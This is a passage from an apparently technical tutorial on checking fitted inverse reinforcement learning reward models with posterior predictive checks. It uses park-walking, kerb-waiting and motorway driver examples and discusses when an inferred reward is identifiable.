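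Under those assumptions the recalibrated check is clearly best. The held-out check beats even the raw ordinary check only when $\delta$ is below about 1.7, where neither rejects more than about one time in six. Changing the split barely helps the held-out check. Its power rises only from 41% to 42% at the best split, which uses 41% of the data for fitting. Holding out a fifth of the data, as is common in machine learning, cuts the power to 24%, and holding out a tenth cuts it to 15%.

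Moran and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data may reduce power, but argue for it because analysts often can't tell how closely a statistic follows the parameters. This argument is weak for maximum-entropy IRL with a few dozen named features, because one regression can measure how closely the statistic follows them. It is stronger for neural rewards, where the regression gives only a lower bound and the model may have memorised its data.

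Moran and colleagues' study of *New York Times* articles illustrates memorisation. They fitted topic models, which treat each article as a mixture of topics, to 100,000 articles. They then inferred each test article's mixture from half its words and checked it against the other half. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 for models with up to 1,000 topics, but the held-out check began to reject models with more than 200. It didn't reject models with very few topics, and they connect this to an earlier finding that models with too few components spread their predictions too widely. The kerb model passes for the same reason. An IRL analyst could copy the design by inferring each person's weights from half their walks and checking them against the rest.

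The held-out p-value also depends on which trajectories the analyst holds out. It is calibrated if the analyst chooses one split beforehand, but not if they try several and report the most favorable result.

### Many small splits

When a model matches the data's average, the power of a single held-out check doesn't grow with more data. Li and Huggins address this with a divided check, which splits the data into $k$ groups, runs a separate held-out check in each, and tests whether the $k$ p-values are uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by measuring the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares. A model that is too spread out gives p-values bunched around one half, which this test can detect. For regular models, they suggest setting $k$ to about $N^{0.49}$, where $N$ is the number of observations.

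At the kerb, fifty people make only 6 groups of about 8, and the test would reject about 1% of the time. With 300 people there would be 16 groups, and it would reject more than 90% of the time. So the divided check can detect that mean waits vary too little if there are enough people, but the standard deviation of the waits shows this with the original fifty.

Fitting an IRL model to sixteen small groups could take nearly sixteen times as long as one ordinary fit. Each fit usually means solving the decision problem over and over, and that takes as long for 8 trajectories as for 300. Li and Huggins expect the total computation to be about the same as for one ordinary fit, but this assumes that smaller groups take less time to fit.

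The prior also matters more when the data are divided. Based on simulations with a Poisson model, they advise against the single split when the prior carries 10% or more of the weight in the posterior, and against the divided split at 1% or more. In the park, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on the grass weight carries about as much weight as a third of a walk. When the analyst fits to 20 walks, that is 1.5% of the total, which is acceptable for a single split. Dividing the 40 walks into 6 groups leaves about 3 for each fit and raises the prior's share to about 9%, which is above the 1% limit for a divided split.

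### Withholding only the information in the statistic

Bayarri and Berger's partial predictive check keeps all the trajectories but removes the statistic's information from the posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D \setminus T) \propto \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(T(D) \mid \theta)}.$$

When $T$ is sufficient, the likelihood cancels, so the check relies on the prior. In the kerb example, if the prior on the penalty for waiting is flat over an unlimited range, the analyst can't run this check on total waiting time because there is no distribution to simulate from.

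Moran and colleagues show that in the Gaussian model, if $T$ is the mean of half the observations, removing its information leaves exactly the posterior from the other half, so the partial check and the held-out check are the same. For other models the partial check can be more efficient, since it may discard only a summary of that half. But the analyst has to derive a new denominator for each statistic, while a held-out check can use the same posterior for all of them.

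### Leaving out one trajectory at a time

Leave-one-out checks use nearly all the data in each fit. For each trajectory, the analyst fits the model to all the others and finds the share of simulated values of the statistic that are no larger than the value observed for the held-out trajectory. If the model is right, these $n$ shares should be close to uniform between 0 and 1.

Refitting the model $n$ times is rarely necessary. The analyst can take draws from the full posterior and weight each one by $1/P(\tau_i \mid \theta)$, which removes trajectory $i$'s contribution. One set of simulations per start state and map is enough. The weights can become unstable when a trajectory strongly influences the fit, which is more likely when the analyst leaves out a person with many trajectories. The analyst may then have to refit the model a few times.

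The shares are not independent, because any two fits use nearly the same data. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that the dependence fades as the data grow but matters when the model has many effective parameters relative to its data. In their simulations with a correct model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a nominal 5% level rejected at most 0.2% of the time. They propose tests that allow for the dependence, and the best calibrated of these rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time.

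That test scores each share by how close it lies to 0 or 1 and then combines the scores, so it detects too many extreme values but never too few. At the kerb, nearly all the shares lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so the test would pass a model that is plainly wrong. Another of their tests compares the smallest share with the value expected for the smallest of fifty, about 0.02, and would readily reject the model. But in the simulations, the power of their tests fell to zero when the data were only slightly less spread out than the model predicted. An analyst should therefore plot the shares as well as test them.

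Unlike the held-out check on the mean, a leave-one-out check on waiting time can reveal the kerb model's misfit, because it examines each person's wait and therefore the shape of the distribution. But leaving people out adds almost nothing to the check, since removing a 14-second wait changes the fitted mean only from 10 seconds to 9.92. Tesso and Vehtari find that when the effective number of parameters is small relative to the data, shares from the full posterior are close to the leave-one-out shares, so the analyst can skip the reweighting.

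### Models with a hidden variable for each person

Some IRL models assign each person or trajectory a hidden variable, such as a type, an intention or a personal set of weights. Dutta and Moran's aggregated posterior check tests such models using three sets of data. The analyst fits the shared parameters to the first set and infers the hidden variables of the people in the second. To simulate a new person, the analyst picks someone at random from the second set, draws a hidden variable from that person's posterior, and simulates behaviour from it. The analyst then compares the simulated behaviour with the third set, which was held out.

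The simulated population therefore follows the people in the data rather than the distribution the model assumed for them. Dutta and Moran demonstrate this with a factor model that assumes normally distributed hidden variables when the true ones form two clusters. Simulations from the assumed distribution almost always failed the check, whereas simulations from the inferred variables gave approximately uniform p-values. This check would likewise pass a model that assumes normally distributed weights for the park visitors who cross the grass on either 20% or 80% of their walks, provided each visitor has enough walks to reveal their weight. The check suits an analyst who needs realistic simulated visitors but not one who wants to test the assumed distribution.

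The check needs a lot of data because, when the parameters are fixed, the third set must be much smaller than the other two. Suppose nearly all the variation is between people and the shared parameters are known exactly. If the second and third sets are the same size, a nominal 5% test rejects a correct model 17% of the time. If the second set has five times as many people as the third, the test still rejects it 7% of the time. Dutta and Moran used 5,000, 5,000 and 1,000 observations for the factor model. With neural networks and up to twice as many observations in each set, their p-values were often not uniform, which they suggest may be due to errors in training or in inferring the hidden variables.

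Few behavioural studies have enough participants to do this. Liu and colleagues simulated in nearly the same way, drawing 75 simulated participants from 28 fitted people. If an analyst held out more than a handful of the 28 to check those simulations against new participants, chance differences among the 28 would start to look like misfit.

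## Choosing a short list of statistics and reading the results

An analyst could check a fitted reward with hundreds of statistics, on either the fitting data or held-out data. They can narrow these to a short list in six steps.

1. State what the reward is for.
2. List the behaviours on which that use depends, with a statistic for each.
3. Strike out the statistics that the fit has matched.
4. Estimate R-squared with the fitted features for the rest, and adjust or replace any statistic with a high value.
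5. Keep a few, perhaps three to six, that test different assumptions.
6. Write down the exact definitions, and how large a gap would matter, before comparing anything with the data.

The 20 people each walked to the playground five times. The park's managers plan to fence off the grass for a month and want the model to predict how many of the 20 this would affect, which is the number who cross the grass at least once, not the total number of crossings. The table sorts some candidate statistics for checking the model with the refitted grass penalty.

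| Candidate statistic | $R^2$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total crossings | 1 | Strike out |
| Crossings in the first half of the walks | 0.5 | Replace with the difference between the halves |
| Difference between the halves | 0 | Keep, to test whether tastes change |
| People who cross at least once | 0.61 | Keep, but hold the total fixed |
| People who always take the same route | 0.60 | Drop, because it nearly duplicates the row above |

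The analyst can easily hold the total fixed here by shuffling the 20 observed crossings at random among the 100 walks. Over many shuffles, an average of 13.6 people get at least one crossing. In the data, 4 people do, so managers who relied on the model would overestimate the number of people affected more than threefold, although the model reproduces the total exactly.

The analyst can fill in the whole table from simulated trajectories, without seeing how the observed statistics compare. Simulation also shows whether a check is worth running. Suppose the analyst suspects that half the people stick to the route of their first walk. In data simulated that way, about 9 people ever cross, and the check would detect the fault roughly 90% of the time. An analyst who has already explored the data can still settle on a list, but should then apply it to trajectories not used in that exploration.

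### Several checks at once

With ten independent calibrated tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten must reach 0.5%. Adding five matched statistics to a list of five informative ones therefore makes misfit harder to detect, because it halves the level that each informative statistic must reach and adds no useful information.

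The correction assumes that each test is calibrated. Ten independent raw checks with an R-squared of 0.5 would produce at least one false alarm less than 1% of the time, so correcting them would remove what little power they have. The analyst should rescale or recalibrate each p-value before applying the correction.

The Bonferroni correction is also too strict when the statistics are correlated. The analyst can instead treat the smallest calibrated p-value as a single statistic, compute it for each replicated data set as well, and find how often it is at least as small as the observed one. This accounts for the correlations because each minimum is taken over statistics computed from the same replicated data set.

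### A driver model on real motorways

Some controllers for automated cars predict how nearby human drivers will respond to the car's next move. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) tested the kind of driver model used in one of the first such controllers, which they rebuilt from the published description and code. The model's reward had features for speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and distance from other vehicles. To their knowledge, nobody had validated such a model on natural traffic for this purpose.

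They extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and fitted separate weights to each one. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, apparently because the optimisation moved towards weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. For each of the other 3,279, they simulated a driver with the fitted weights in the same scene and gave it the full future paths of the neighbouring cars.

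They first recorded which manoeuvre each simulated driver made.

| Manoeuvre | Simulated drivers | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

The 100% comes from selection, because the researchers kept only scenes in which the driver changed lane. A correct model with some randomness would sometimes stay in lane in those scenes, so the 18.1% is not clear evidence of a fault. Selection can't explain the collisions and departures from the road, which together make up 41.7%. The test also favoured the model, because the model was tested on the scenes used to fit it and the researchers had set the shapes of its features partly by counting acceptable manoeuvres in 15 of the demonstrations.

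Next, they examined how the simulated drivers carried out the acceptable manoeuvres. When changing lane, simulated drivers were on average 0.85 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for real drivers. They were also closing in on it faster, with an average inverse time to collision of 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for real drivers. These values correspond to about 2 and 5 seconds from impact. When following another car, real drivers let the gap vary around a preferred value, but most simulated drivers closed in and tailgated.

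Siebinga and colleagues separated the two stages because a model can have a low distance error and still produce a collision. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, drive side by side in the centres of lanes 4 metres wide. If a simulated car follows the real path for 13 seconds and then swerves 2.1 metres towards its neighbour for one second, it crashes, but its average error is only 0.15 metres. Ranking models by average distance error would favour it over a car that stays half a metre off the real path throughout and doesn't crash.

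They traced the failures to two causes. The first was the planning horizon of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at the average speed travels 6 metres. Moving into a slow, crowded lane to overtake a lorry further ahead brings no benefit within that time. The second, which more demonstrations would not correct, was the shape of the collision feature. It penalised closeness to another vehicle regardless of relative speed. When a real driver moved into a gap that the feature penalised, the model could fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. The simulated driver then stayed in lane and ran into the car ahead.

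The study was only a partial posterior predictive check. Each simulated driver always took the best action under a single set of weights, so the results omit both the uncertainty about the weights and the randomness that the fitting assumed.

Members of the same group later tested the original controller with people in a driving simulator, without repairing the IRL model (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*). They used merges between two human drivers as the baseline and measured merging success, workload, perceived safety and opinions of the other car's driving. These measures show what it is like to drive beside the controller, which no check of the driver model could show.

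In *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025) modelled drivers as keeping to a plan until the risk they perceive passes a threshold, rather than as maximising reward. They again checked both manoeuvres and safety margins. In all but 2 of 900 simulations, the merging car changed lane before the merge lane ended. But the researchers tuned some parameters to make the simulated behaviour resemble human data, so part of the agreement comes from the tuning.

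### How large a gap matters

With enough data, even a trivial gap gives an extreme p-value. In one game from *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 67 people each chose 150 times whether to work or shirk. They switched on 45.5% of rounds, while the study's best model switched on 47.9%, with 95% of simulations between about 47% and 49%. The model would fail a p-value test. But the gap is only three or four switches per person, well inside the study's margin of ±5 percentage points, so the researchers accepted the model on this statistic.

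Their rule also rejects a statistic if fewer than 2.5% of the simulated gaps lie within the margin, and leaves it undecided if the figure is between 2.5% and the 97.5% needed for acceptance. The rule therefore doesn't accept a statistic just because the data set is small and noisy. For the walker who crossed the lawn on 29 of 40 days, only about 38% of simulated shares lie within 0.05 of the observed one, even though the fit matched the average. The analyst would need about 800 walks to accept even this matched statistic.

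A margin of ±0.05 suits choices that people make about half the time, but it is far too wide for rare events. A driver model that crashed on 4% of lane changes would be within 0.05 of the human rate. Siebinga and colleagues recommend setting the margin separately for each controller, based on which prediction errors still let it drive safely, but they set no margin themselves because they had no controller to test. An error of two people might not matter to the park's managers, but an error of nine would.

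### Statistics chosen by people and by machines

People tend to choose statistics for faults they have already thought of. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, propose the statistics. They gave it a description of the data and the statistical model's code, and it wrote each statistic as a short Python function. They then used ordinary predictive p-values with a Bonferroni correction to select which discrepancies to report.

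In one test, a model of radon levels in houses omitted whether each measurement came from the basement or the first floor. Of 20 criticisms, 5 were statistically significant. Four identified the missing variable, and the fifth showed only that the model got the range of values wrong. When a language model criticised the predictions directly, without a significance test, the revisions often added every available variable, including irrelevant ones.

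In simulated tests with 24 proposals each, CriticAL detected more faults than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and the variance, at every false-alarm rate. This pair is a weak baseline. One test fitted a normal model to heavy-tailed data, and such a fit nearly matches both statistics. CriticAL proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which the fit does not match.

On real data sets, model revisions based on these proposals also beat the original model by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Many successful proposals compared subgroups, such as the spread of radon levels on each floor. But the language model was given neither the data nor the predictions, and its proposals didn't catch that one model predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo and would probably propose better statistics.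 An IRL analyst can screen their proposals with the same R-squared regression as any others.

**Classifiers.** An analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish real trajectories from simulated ones, then measure its accuracy on unseen trajectories. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. In the kerb example, a classifier that labelled only waits of 7 to 13 seconds as real would be right about 82% of the time, if the real waits follow a bell curve.

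If the classifier were a logistic regression on the fitted feature counts, it would learn nothing, because its training starts from the difference between the real and simulated average counts, which the fit has made zero. Adversarial IRL trains its policy against a classifier, so a check on such a model needs a new classifier with different inputs. A classifier can also tell real data from simulated data for trivial reasons, such as jitter in real location records that the simulations lack.

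**Kernel two-sample tests.** These tests replace the classifier with a measure of similarity between two trajectories, called a kernel and written $k$. The statistic is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(\tau,\tau') + \mathbb{E}\,k(\rho,\rho') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(\tau,\rho),$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are real trajectories and $\rho$ and $\rho'$ simulated ones. It is large when trajectories resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. With a suitable kernel and enough data, the test can detect any difference between the two distributions. If the kernel is just the product of the feature counts, however, the statistic is the squared difference between the average counts, which is matched. A smooth kernel that treats even distant trajectories as similar comes close to the same thing.

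For both methods, the p-value should come from treating replicated data sets as if they were real, one at a time. With a classifier, that means retraining it for each one.

Classifier and kernel tests can detect faults that nobody anticipated, but an analyst can't tell from a result such as "82% accuracy" what to change. A sensible list has a few named statistics chosen for the intended use, some perhaps proposed by a language model, plus one classifier or kernel test as a safeguard. If the model passes the checks on the named statistics but fails the safeguard test, the analyst can look at the trajectories that the classifier labels most confidently, define a named statistic that measures the difference, and test it on new data.

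### From a failed check to the next model

A failed check rarely has a single possible cause. The table gives the one to investigate first.

| Failed check | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a fitted feature, with predictable outcomes | Unfinished optimisation or a faulty simulation | Correct the code before changing the model |
| Average of a fitted feature, with random outcomes | Wrong transition probabilities | Estimate them again |
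| Visits to a place, or an omitted feature | Missing reward feature | Add the feature |
| Spread of counts between people | Different tastes, or habit | Give each person their own weights or policy |
| Waiting times or long paths, although the mean fits | The state omits elapsed time or memory | Add time or recent history to the state |
| Fitted feature in a new place only | The feature stands in for something else | Replace it, for instance grass with the fence |
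| Collisions or other events that people avoid | Short planning horizon or badly shaped feature | Lengthen the horizon or redesign the feature |
| Rollouts, although one-step predictions fit | Small errors that accumulate | Find the states where rollouts leave the observed paths |
| Classifier or kernel test only | Unknown, possibly a recording artefact | Define a named statistic and collect new data |

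It is best to make one change at a time, because a new reward feature can compensate for a fault in the planning model. An analyst who adds a feature and lengthens the planning horizon together won't know which change removed the discrepancy.

### What a pass leaves open

If the model passes every check on the list, other rewards would pass too, because they produce exactly the same behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy unchanged, for both the softmax over optimal values and causal maximum entropy.

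One is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the park, without discounting, this could mean a bonus of 5 for stepping onto the lawn and a penalty of 5 for stepping off it. Every walk that crosses the lawn collects both, so no walk becomes more or less attractive. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, when the reward depends only on the state and action, such potentials are the only ambiguity, provided that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

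The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a sprinkler wets the walker on 10% of lawn crossings, and the walker chooses the lawn on 75% of days. One reward that could explain this values wet and dry crossings equally. Another makes a dry crossing worth 1 more and a wet one worth 9 less. Since $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, both rewards predict 75%, and no statistic computed from these walks can distinguish them.

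If the sprinkler runs half the time, the first reward still predicts 75%, but under the second, a crossing loses 4 on average and the prediction falls to about 5%. Even a small change in the environment can have this effect if the hidden values are large enough. With 100 and −900 in place of 1 and −9, raising the sprinkler's rate from 10% to 11% lowers the average by 10, and the walker would almost never cross.

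Skalse and Abate prove the general result that, after any change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour differ as much as possible in the new environment, under the distance measure they use. These are worst cases. A prior or a short list of features would exclude a reward of −900 for getting wet, but the predictive check would not. This ambiguity is harmless if the analyst uses the reward only in the environment where they learned it.

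Different planners can also produce the same behaviour. In the original park example, the lawn route is worth −9 and the gravel route −10, and a walker who favours higher rewards takes the lawn 73% of the time. A walker who favours lower rewards does the same if the lawn is worth 9 and the gravel 10. *Inverse Decision Modeling* notes that, without an assumption about the planner, behaviour alone generally reveals nothing useful about what drives it.

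Less bizarre errors can also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some maximum-entropy reward, which need not be the agent's own. A model with a separate weight for every state and action can therefore simulate people's behaviour perfectly even with the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can also absorb beliefs and constraints that the state omits. For example, if a walker avoids a lawn because they wrongly believe it is closed, the model may infer that they dislike grass.

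Observing people in more than one environment can remove some of this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant, and a result that observing people with different planning horizons reveals both the reward and the discount factor. In the park, a few weeks of walks with the sprinkler running half the time would distinguish the two rewards, because one predicts crossings on 75% of days and the other on 5%. The walks would not distinguish the walker who favours high rewards from the one who favours low ones, because reversing both the planner and every reward gives the same behaviour in any environment.
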